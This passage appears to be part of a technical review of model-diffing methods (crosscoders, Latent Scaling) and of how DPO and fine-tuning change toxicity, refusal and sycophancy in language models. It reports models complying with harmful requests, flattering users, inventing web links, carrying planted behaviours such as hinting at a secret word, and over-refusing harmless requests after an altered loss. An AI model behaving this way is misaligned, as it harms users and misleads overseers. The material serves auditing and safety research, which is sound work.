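rebuilt h_base = constant + sum over latents of fⱼ × dⱼ,base

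rebuilt h_chat = constant + sum over latents of fⱼ × dⱼ,chat

Each latent therefore has one strength but two directions, one per model. For example, a latent for French text is active on the same tokens in both models, but its two directions can point different ways or have very different lengths. The length of a direction is called its norm, written ‖d‖.

The original version, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns the dictionary by minimising this loss:

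loss = ‖h_base − rebuilt h_base‖² + ‖h_chat − rebuilt h_chat‖² + μ × sum over latents of fⱼ × (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation. The last is an L1 penalty on every active latent, proportional to the latent's strength and norms, so that the crosscoder uses only a few latents at a time. μ sets the weight of this penalty.

To decide whether a latent belongs to one model or both, researchers compare its two norms:

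relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two)

The result is 1 if the base model's direction has shrunk to nothing, 0 if the chat model's has, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Here are four latents with invented norms:

| Latent | Norm in base model | Norm in chat model | Relative norm | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.55 | Shared |
| B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.95 | Chat only |
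| C | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Base only |
| D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.75 | None |

For latent B, the difference is 1.8, which is 0.9 of the larger norm, so the result is ½ × (1 + 0.9) = 0.95. Under the usual cut-offs, a latent is labelled chat-only at 0.9 and above, base-only at 0.1 and below, and shared from 0.4 to 0.6. A chat-only latent therefore has a norm in the base model that is at most a fifth of its norm in the chat model.

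### Thousands of latents that only one model seemed to have

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups. Most latents were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, but the researchers could not readily interpret most of them.

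Kissane and co-workers soon followed with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, releasing a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. Of the crosscoder's 16,384 latents, 265 were chat only and 98 base only. *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), another early project on the same models, from MATS, reported as a key finding that some chat-only latents were highly interpretable.

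In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why so many exclusive latents were hard to interpret. They found that these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently on unrelated texts. They attributed this to competition for space in the crosscoder's dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one, so an exclusive latent has to cover several concepts to reduce the error enough to get a place.

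Experiments on artificial activations supported this. With 700 true concepts and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents were active more often than the shared ones, but with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents they were not. The researchers then forced about 10,000 of 250,000 latents to be shared and gave them a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty. This left more room for the other latents, and most of the exclusive ones became interpretable.

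A latent can be easy to interpret and still not be exclusive to one model, though. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeatedly found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. This symmetry is suspicious because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many concepts as it adds. They suggested that fine-tuning had slightly changed when each concept is active, and that the crosscoder had represented each changed concept as two exclusive latents.

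### How the penalty creates a false difference

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced much of the problem to the L1 penalty. They identified two ways it can make a shared concept look unique to the chat model.

They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a size of 1.0 in the chat model's activations and 0.4 in the base model's, its latent has a strength of 1 whenever it is active, and μ is 0.8. Fully representing the concept in the base model would remove a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16, but add a penalty of 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. A shorter base direction would also add more penalty than the error it removed, so training reduces the direction to zero. In the chat model, the concept is large enough that representing it removes more error than the penalty adds, and its direction settles at a length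 of 0.6. The relative norm is then 1, although the concept's actual sizes in the two models would give 0.8. The base model's share of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to rebuild.

The other failure, Latent Decoupling, happens because the penalty adds up the two norms separately. A shared latent with a norm of 1 in each model adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty per unit of strength. If the crosscoder instead uses a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a norm of 1, they also add 2 when both are active, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent, which is the accurate description. The base model's version of the concept can also be spread over several other latents, so the chat-only latent may have no obvious counterpart.

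Minder and colleagues found 109 twin pairs in their own crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only latent that pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of these pairs were mostly active on different texts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it in different situations. That is a real difference between the models, but the label "chat only" wrongly implies that the base model lacks the concept.

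### Latent Scaling

To check whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues try to find it there. Their test, Latent Scaling, takes the latent's direction in the chat model and asks what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations whenever the latent is active:

β_base = the number β that minimises the sum over texts of ‖β × f × d_chat − h_base‖²

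They compute β_chat in the same way from the chat model's activations and divide:

ratio = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the base model's activations contain almost nothing in that direction, and a ratio near 1 means the concept is about equally present in both models. For the concept with sizes 0.4 and 1.0, the ratio would be about 0.4 if nothing else lay along its direction, even though the crosscoder gave the base model a norm of zero.

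Two variants of the ratio distinguish the two failures. If the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error, the cause was Complete Shrinkage. If it appears in the rebuilt activation, other latents already represent it, and the cause was Latent Decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific only if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the rebuilt activation. The second limit is lenient, since a concept could pass with nearly half its chat-model strength in the rebuilt base activation.

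Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in their L1 crosscoder still failed. Error ratios reached about 0.5, and many ratios for the rebuilt activation fell in the same range as those of shared latents. Latents with high ratios were also harder to interpret. The crosscoder that other researchers trained independently for the open replication also had both problems, although some of its chat-only latents did look distinctive.

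### A quota instead of a penalty

The remedy is to limit the number of active latents directly with BatchTopK, a method first developed for sparse autoencoders. It keeps the strongest latent activations across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues allowed an average of 100 active latents per token, the same average as in their L1 crosscoder.

This removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage, because a small direction in the base model no longer costs anything once the latent is active. It also discourages Latent Decoupling, since a pair of exclusive latents takes up two places in the quota where a shared latent takes up one. With the same models, layer and dictionary size of 73,728, the labels changed dramatically:

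| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder also described the models better, accounting for 87.6% of the variation in held-out activations, against 84.4% for the L1 version. Most of its chat-only latents passed Latent Scaling, and the relative norm now agreed closely with the two ratios. The researchers saw the same contrast between the crosscoders in two Llama models and in models trained by reinforcement learning for reasoning and medicine.

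They also conclude that BatchTopK finds more truly chat-specific latents than the L1 version, although it labels only 134 as chat only. To compare the two, they took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms and counted how many passed the ratio tests. All but 134 of those latents have relative norms below the usual cut-off of 0.9. Many of the additional latents may therefore represent concepts that were weakly present in the base model and that chat training greatly strengthened.

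### The latents that changed behaviour

Minder and colleagues then used a form of cross-model patching to test whether the surviving latents matter. They took the base model's middle-layer activation, added what a chosen set of latents contributes in the chat model, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

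Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured in each answer and 59% over whole answers. Both kinds of crosscoder did equally well here, so the L1 version had captured the difference between the models but labelled it badly. The researchers then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents in half by relative norm. For the first nine tokens, the upper half closed 50% of the gap and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the upper half did no better than the lower half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the upper half did almost as well as the upper half in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

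The crosscoder still missed a lot. Over whole answers, patching in only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than patching in the whole dictionary. Someone who looks only among the latents for a missing mechanism could therefore overlook it.

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder have clear subjects. One is active when the user states something false. Another is active on questions about the model's own experiences. It was more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?". Several concern refusal and distinguish between reasons to refuse, such as requests for harmful instructions and remarks that stereotype a group.

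Steering showed that two of the refusal latents affect what the model writes. The researchers asked the chat model how to make cheese, which it would normally explain. When they turned up the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it could not give instructions and mentioned safety precautions. When they turned up the latent for stereotypes to five times its maximum natural level, the model warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it went on to talk about making cheese, so turning up either latent started a refusal but did not sustain it.

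About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. When the researchers used the chat model's full activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else, they closed the gap as much as they did with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly more. Much of the difference between the chat and base models therefore depends on a few positions in the text. The crosscoder from the open replication was not trained on text with template tokens, which may partly explain why it found so few chat-only latents.

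### When the missing mechanism is there after all

A researcher who used the L1 crosscoder to find what the base model lacks would have got 3,176 candidates, most of them wrong. These errors are the kind that matters most for diagnosis. Complete Shrinkage can make a weak mechanism look missing, because the penalty tends to erase faint signals, such as those a weak version of LLaMA-7B's box-tracking mechanism might produce. Latent Decoupling can do the same to a mechanism that the model has at full strength but represents differently or uses on other texts.

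If the mechanism is missing, the developer has to teach it to the model, perhaps with new data or an extra training target. If it is weak or unused, a short fine-tuning run or a different prompt may be enough. When a behaviour is dangerous, wrongly reporting that it is absent is worse than wasting a training run.

Latent Scaling lowers this risk but can't remove it. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that is now active on different texts. They also studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, so a mechanism that the base model computes in a later layer would look missing.

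BatchTopK can also miss real differences. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. BatchTopK selects the shared latent because its total reduction is larger, 1.2 to 1.0, although the exclusive one may be the difference the researcher is looking for. They tried giving each model its own quota, which produced more chat-only latents, but the additional ones suffered from Latent Decoupling. Later crosscoder designs balance false differences against missed ones in different ways.

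### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders are most likely to miss differences after narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on one subject or habit. Such training can strongly affect behaviour while changing the activations only slightly and on few texts. Describing the change therefore does little to reduce the crosscoder's training error, so its limited capacity goes to common concepts that both models share.

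Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore train the crosscoder on the difference itself. They reserve 20% of the latents for shared concepts and add a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

delta loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − sum over non-shared latents of fⱼ × (dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,base)‖²

They also choose texts that are likely to show the difference. They have the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then run both models over all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers tend to contain traces of its training even when the prompt is unrelated to that training. They usually include some of the fine-tuning data too, but report similar results without it.

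They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, such as belief in a false fact or a habit of hinting at a secret word. For each model, they steered with the three non-shared latents that had the most extreme relative norms, using neutral prompts such as "What is on your mind?". They report that the method consistently found latents that controlled the planted behaviour and that earlier crosscoders did not find comparable ones. Methods that examine activation differences without a dictionary did equally well, so the method has an advantage only over other crosscoders.

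Kassem and colleagues also steer the base model with the direction they found. If the base model then shows the behaviour, it already had the later parts needed to produce it, and fine-tuning mainly taught the model to activate that direction. This step is particularly useful for diagnosis because comparing the two norms can't reveal this.

### Models with different architectures

Models with different architectures have the opposite problem, since almost everything about their activations differs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the source of the latents for Chinese Communist Party rhetoric and copyright refusals described earlier, uses a dedicated-feature crosscoder. This divides the dictionary before training into one part that can describe only the first model, one that can describe only the second, and one that describes both. The design forces an exclusive latent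 to have a norm of exactly zero in the other model.

In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found only one broad latent for Party rhetoric. The dedicated design also found separate latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Across 30 prompts, steering with the main latent for Party rhetoric changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's.

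The researchers tested both designs on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, with 51 exclusive to each of two simulated models. The dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. But it usually also reported more false differences, meaning latents in the exclusive parts that stood for shared concepts or for no concept at all.

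*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* argues that this trade-off is good for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a harmless one. It is less suitable for diagnosing a failed training run, because someone may spend time and computing power teaching a model what it already knows. The paper acknowledges that most of its exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and recommends the method as a first screening before other tests. The broad latent for Party rhetoric appeared in every training run, but the narrower ones and the one for American exceptionalism appeared only in some.

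The paper also warns that calling a latent "exclusive" to one model doesn't mean the other model lacks the knowledge. Llama has no direction that matches Qwen's latent for Party rhetoric, but it may represent the same knowledge in a form that the crosscoder can't match.

### If the two models are the same

The most direct check for false differences would be comparing a model with an exact copy of itself, since any latent exclusive to one copy would be wrong. L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders should behave quite differently in this test. In an L1 crosscoder, Complete Shrinkage could not affect one copy more than the other, because every concept is equally strong in both. Latent Decoupling could still occur, although limited space in the dictionary would discourage it. BatchTopK discourages it further because the false pair uses two places in the quota.

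If a Delta-Crosscoder compared two identical copies of a model on the same text, the difference between them would be zero, and the delta loss would push each latent's two directions together. The procedure would still select the three most extreme latents, however small their differences, so the steering tests would have to reject them. All ten models in the tests described above had a planted behaviour, so those results can't show how well steering rejects such latents.

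A dedicated-feature crosscoder would almost certainly report differences between two copies of the same model. It reserves some latents for each model before its training begins, and these exclusive latents can reduce the error in their own model whether or not the other model has the same concept. The closest the researchers came to this test was with ordinary pairs of base and fine-tuned models. In preliminary experiments they found "mirror features", apparently the same kind of matching exclusive latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found for both models. The design is therefore a poor choice for closely related models, which offer the best-controlled comparisons.

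### Why one chat model beats another

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to explain a difference in performance between Gemma-2-9b-it, a chat model from Google, and a version trained further with SimPO, a method that uses people's preferences between answers. The SimPO version scored 20 points higher on LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer its answer about 53% of the time.

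Style accounted for part of this small lead, which shrank to 15 points when LMArena corrected for features such as length and formatting. In mathematics, the same correction turned a lead of 10 points into a deficit of 12. The researchers wanted to know which abilities, if any, had really changed.

They first compared the two chat models directly with a BatchTopK crosscoder. This was the comparison that most directly addressed the question, but it found nothing to explain the lead. No latents were exclusive to either model, and most relative norms lay between 0.3 and 0.6. This could mean that SimPO only adjusted how strongly the model uses concepts it already had. But BatchTopK favours shared latents, so the crosscoder could also have missed a small new mechanism.

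Boughorbel and colleagues then compared each chat model with the original base model instead. Latent Scaling left 113 latents unique to Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 unique to the SimPO version. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, labelled them from the texts that activated them, and the researchers compared the share of latents in each category. The published percentages imply slightly smaller totals of 112 and 89, and from these one can work out the numbers of latents:

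| Category | Gemma-2-9b-it | SimPO version | Reported change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% |
| Linguistic abilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% |
| Instruction following | 2 | 4 | +151.7% |
| Hallucination detection | 4 | 1 | −68.5% |

The large percentages come from tiny differences in the number of latents. Safety gained a single latent, and its share rose mainly because the SimPO version had fewer latents in total. Such differences could easily be due to chance, or to how a particular training run divided concepts into latents. The number of latents is also a poor measure of ability, since a crosscoder can represent one skill with a single latent or with several narrow ones.

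The categories also match the votes poorly. Instruction following had one of the largest reported increases, but the SimPO version led by only 12 points there, compared with 20 overall. Boughorbel and colleagues connect the increase in linguistic latents with better scores in English, German and Chinese, but scores in Japanese and Korean fell, a drop that could not be seen in the latents.

They acknowledge that their method can't establish what caused the difference in performance. The results suggest a few hypotheses, of which the possible loss of hallucination detection is the most worrying. One could test it by steering Gemma-2-9b-it to turn down the four latents and checking whether the model makes up more facts. Explaining the lead would also require transferring the differences between the two chat models from one to the other and checking whether people's preferences change accordingly.

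## Safety training that holds and safety training that fails

SimPO and similar methods train a language model on preferences between pairs of answers. Developers also use these methods to make models safer, by training them to prefer answers that refuse dangerous requests or avoid abusive language. This safety training can fail from the start, or its effect can wear off with further training. Diagnosing the failure requires tracking both the mechanism that produces harmful output and the one that suppresses it. Safety training can succeed without removing the harmful mechanism, and the protective mechanism can still work in a model whose safety training has failed.

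### Toxic neurons that stay in the model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method of this kind. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training widens the gap in probability between the two answers, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model:

margin = log(new probability of preferred answer / old probability) − log(new probability of rejected answer / old probability)

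loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the margin grows. β is a fixed setting that scales the margin.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, then compared the result with the original model. They trained on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each pair having one toxic and one nontoxic continuation. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average score from an automated toxicity detector fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

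To find out what had changed, they looked at single MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed direction vᵢ to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's activity mᵢ. The activity depends on how well the incoming activation x matches the neuron's trigger direction kᵢ:

MLP output = sum over neurons of mᵢ × vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here f is a fixed function that leaves a neuron almost inactive when the match is poor. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then picked out the 128 neurons whose output directions were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these neurons make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting the output direction of one of them from the original model's final activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

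DPO had barely changed the weights of these neurons or the rest of the model. But the neurons were less active after training because many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had taught the model to bypass the toxic neurons without removing them. To check this, they multiplied the trigger directions of seven toxic neurons by ten, and the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

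This is good evidence that the model could still produce toxic text, but much weaker evidence about how DPO had reduced the toxicity. Making a few toxic neurons ten times as sensitive could produce toxic text whether or not DPO had worked by reducing their activity.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a revision that Lee also co-wrote, measured what the earlier experiment had left open. The researchers ran the original model with its toxic neurons set to their average activity after DPO, and changed nothing else. If DPO works by making these neurons less active, this patch should produce most of the drop in toxicity.

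They repeated the test on three newer models, using a different toxicity detector. The last two columns give the recovery fraction of each patch. The figures in the last column follow from the published scores:

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | 256 most toxic neurons | Four broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
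| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons therefore explain at most a quarter of the effect, and almost none of it in two of the models. The patch is crude because it holds each neuron at one average value for every token, but that alone is unlikely to account for such large gaps.

Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over the whole network. In slightly more than half of all MLP neurons, DPO reduced what the neuron adds along the toxic direction. Yang and colleagues sorted these neurons into four groups by whether their output points towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation is normally positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away from it. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect or exceeded it, which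 was possible because the patch left out the neurons whose contribution along the toxic direction DPO had increased.

That large effect is unsurprising because the four groups contain, by definition, every neuron whose change lowered toxicity according to the probe. A better test used nothing from the DPO model. It changed the activity of 55% of each original model's neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. These small shifts were enough to make all four models at least as non-toxic as they were after DPO, though their text matched real Wikipedia continuations somewhat less well.

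Both studies support the view that DPO suppresses the toxic mechanism without removing it, but they differ on what suppresses it. The neurons that Lee and colleagues found were easy to interpret and could control the behaviour, yet they accounted for little of the change that DPO made. Only patching from the model after DPO into the model before it could show this. Lee and colleagues also examined only GPT-2 Medium, which turned out to be the model where the toxic neurons mattered most.

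The revised account also simplifies, by treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so they could no longer be sorted consistently into the four groups. Yang and colleagues also suggest that small disturbances almost anywhere in a model could bring the toxicity back. This is plausible, but their main experiments lowered toxicity in models without safety training and did not test how easily it returns in models with it.

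### Refusals that vanish at the end of the reasoning

In studies of refusal, researchers look for the protective mechanism. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Some of these models comply with many harmful requests. They may fail to detect that the requests are harmful, or detect it and comply anyway.

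To tell these apart, the researchers trained a linear probe on 256 examples. The probe used a model's last-layer activations to predict whether the model would refuse, and it was right on more than 95% of new examples. The researchers then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning to get a refusal score between 0 and 1 for each.

In the poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose and then plateaued at about the same level as in safer models. It dropped suddenly at the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop.

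The closing marker is the same for every request, so anything that distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one has to reach it through attention. The researchers therefore took what each attention head adds to the activation at the drop and gave it to the probe on its own:

contribution of a head = w · (what the head adds) + b

Here w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative contributions. Yin and colleagues call these heads refusal suppression heads. When they disabled the 3% of heads with the most negative contributions, the poorly aligned models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of the test requests.

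They conclude that these models have a working refusal mechanism that something else suppresses. The experiment with the heads fits this diagnosis well, because disabling a few of them in the failed model was enough to restore the behaviour.

The probe is the weaker part of the argument. Its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal answers from everyday conversations, so it may detect a harmful subject rather than an intention to refuse. The long plateau would then show that the model recognises harm, which is still informative, but the drop might only mean that the closing marker holds less information about the subject.

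Disabling the heads changed what the models wrote, so that result doesn't depend on the interpretation. However, a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense also has a low rate of harmful answers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that disabling heads can harm other abilities and that disabling too many can make the text incoherent. Their safer models also differ from the others in architecture and training, so the models are not matched pairs.

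### Choosing training examples by the size of the drop

A model that already has a refusal mechanism should need only a little training to use it. Yin and colleagues tested this prediction with a collection of 40,000 safety training examples. They scored each one by how far the model's refusal score fell:

misalignment score = highest refusal score during the reasoning − refusal score at the end

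They then fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on the 700 examples with the highest scores. On one set of harmful requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in the other. Training on all 40,000 examples lowered the shares slightly further, to 2.5% and 1.0%, but reduced general ability more. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, fell by between two and two and a half percentage points after training on all the examples and by one point or less after training on the 700.

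The success of such a small dataset supports the view that the mechanism was already there. It is weaker evidence that the drop is a good way to choose examples, because a few hundred safety examples of any kind might be enough. Another filter, which used a language model as the judge, kept 5,600 examples and gave similar safety. Training on 700 random examples would show how much the selection matters.

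### Preference data that taught compliance

Safety can also get worse during the stage of training meant to improve a model's answers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers and then applied DPO with Dolci, a public dataset from the Allen Institute for AI with about 260,000 preference pairs. The final model did better on reasoning and knowledge tests than its starting point, but gave harmful answers to 21.7% of the requests in the safety tests, up from 15.7%.

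They looked for the cause in the data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the starting model's activations served as a list of concepts the model already had, and the search went as follows:

1. Run the autoencoder on both answers in every pair and record which latents are active.
2. Group latents that tend to be active together, so that each group represents a broader concept, such as refusing.
3. Group the pairs whose answers involve similar concepts, ignoring which answer was preferred.
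4. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
5. Discard any result that doesn't point the same way in both halves of the data.

A large positive result predicts that DPO will make the concept more common in the model's answers. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed after training. They also pointed to many pairs in which the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request.

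To test whether such pairs caused the loss of safety, the researchers scored each answer for refusal, using a simpler tool than the autoencoder. They computed a refusal direction by subtracting the starting model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, then measured how strongly each answer's activations pointed along it. They removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored furthest above the preferred one and repeated the training.

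They also tried keeping all the pairs and altering the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × margin + λ × (refusal score of preferred answer − refusal score of rejected answer))

With a negative λ, this makes the model learn less from pairs that reward compliance and more from pairs that reward refusal. For example, if λ is −2 and the rejected answer refuses more strongly, with a difference of −1.5, the extra term is +3. A pair's influence on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(the value in brackets). At the start of training the margin is zero, so this factor is 0.5 without the extra term and about 0.05 with it. If the preferred answer refuses more strongly by the same amount, the factor rises to 0.95.

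Bhalla and colleagues ran both repairs on four models, with these average safety scores, where 1 is best:

| Model | Before DPO | After ordinary DPO | 5% of pairs removed | Altered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.835 | 0.917 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.902 | 0.947 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.904 | 0.815 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.911 | 0.775 | 0.917 | 0.957 |

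The 70-billion-parameter model used a different preference dataset, so the problem is not peculiar to Dolci.

Removing pairs is the better test of the diagnosis. It undid the whole loss of safety in three models and about 85% of it in Llama, which is strong evidence that those pairs were responsible. The table shows the best of several settings for the two smaller models, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but the researchers tried only one removal setting for the two larger models. Removing a random 5% of pairs would be a useful control.

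The altered loss achieved higher scores partly by making the models more cautious in general. After ordinary DPO, Llama complied with 98.8% of harmless requests from one of the safety tests. With the altered loss it complied with 84.4%, below even the 88.8% before DPO. With pairs removed, it complied with 96.0%.

### Behaviours that the data did not explain

Bhalla and colleagues ran a second search, which selected pairs by the concepts in their prompts and then compared the preferred and rejected answers. It found several narrower problems, but removing the suspected pairs worked badly for these. Llama's answers to 100 prompts about sensitive topics contained 37 invented web links before DPO and 412 afterwards. The researchers removed the pairs whose preferred answers contained links, nearly 4% of the dataset, but the retrained model's answers still contained 354 invented links.

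Llama had also become more likely to write a peculiar kind of fan fiction. Removing the pairs that appeared to teach this made no real difference. The researchers then found a much larger group of such stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. They suggest that other pairs in Dolci had strengthened a tendency the model already had.

A group of examples can predict a change correctly without being necessary for it. Many other examples may push the model the same way, each too weakly to stand out. Compliance with unsafe requests was easier to trace, probably because the model learned it from relatively few pairs and those pairs could be identified using one direction.

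### Whether the refusal direction survived

DPO on pairs that reward compliance could damage the refusal mechanism or just make the model use it less. To find out which, Bhalla and colleagues took the refusal direction from each starting model, steered the trained models with it at various strengths, and measured how often they refused 200 held-out prompts. If DPO had destroyed the mechanism or moved it to another direction, the original direction should have lost its effect.

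The direction could still make the model comply after ordinary DPO and after both repairs described above. In a third repair, the researchers steered the model away from refusal while it learned the preferred answers, hoping it would compensate by learning to refuse more. The direction was less effective after this training. A direction recalculated from the trained model was also less effective, so the training had not simply rotated the direction.

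Steering therefore shows that the refusal mechanism was present in the models that DPO had made less safe. The reason they used it less is not as clear. They may have activated the direction less strongly for harmful requests, or needed a stronger signal before refusing. The rise in compliance with harmless requests fits either explanation. Of the three possible diagnoses, a mechanism that is too weak or underused fits best, because nothing in these experiments points to a separate part that blocks refusals.

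### Refusal after training for sycophancy

Dolci also had the side effect of making Llama praise users more when they asked about physics. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. Fine-tuning can harm a model's behavior well outside the subject of the training data, and in the worst case make the model broadly misaligned. Sycophancy might affect refusals in particular, since a model that tends to agree with users is less likely to refuse their requests.

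In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three Qwen3.5 base models, each on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then gave each model 296 harmful requests, first unchanged and then with a sentence or two added to put emotional pressure on the model to comply. Under pressure, the refusal rate fell by 7.8 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model, 25.3 in the 9-billion one and 27.7 in the 35-billion one.

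To find out whether sycophancy was responsible, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a latent that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They then repeated the fine-tuning, adding the latent's direction to the model's activations throughout. Because the added direction already supplied some of the sycophancy, the weights had less of it to learn. When the researchers removed the direction for testing, the largest model's rate of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

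Refusal under pressure also recovered. It rose by 14.5 points in the 9-billion-parameter model, more than half of what it had lost, and by 26.4 points in the 35-billion model, about 95% of the loss. The smallest model gained 17.6 points and ended above its original level, but with a revised training recipe that the researchers describe as exploratory.

The evidence that sycophancy causes the failures looks weaker when requests came without pressure. In the smallest model, the intervention cut sycophancy by 43 points, but refusals fell by another 7.1 points. In the largest, refusals rose by only 1.7 points, and random directions could produce similar gains. Adding the opposite direction during training made all three models more sycophantic, yet two of them refused as often as before or slightly more often.

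The researchers found the sycophancy direction by comparing answers in seven kinds of situation, including harmful requests. The direction may therefore partly represent compliance with such requests, and supplying it during training could protect refusals even if sycophancy played no role. A direction found without those examples would better test whether sycophancy matters.

The refusal mechanism was clearly still present after fine-tuning. The published changes imply that the largest model's refusal rate under pressure fell from about 92% to about 64% after fine-tuning, while the model still refused roughly 80% of the requests without pressure. Training may have weakened the mechanism or taught the model to override it. This remains open because Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the models still recognised the requests as harmful. Researchers could test this by training a probe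 on harmful requests, with and without refusals, and applying it to each model before and after fine-tuning.

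## Narrow fine-tuning that does or does not spread into broad misalignment

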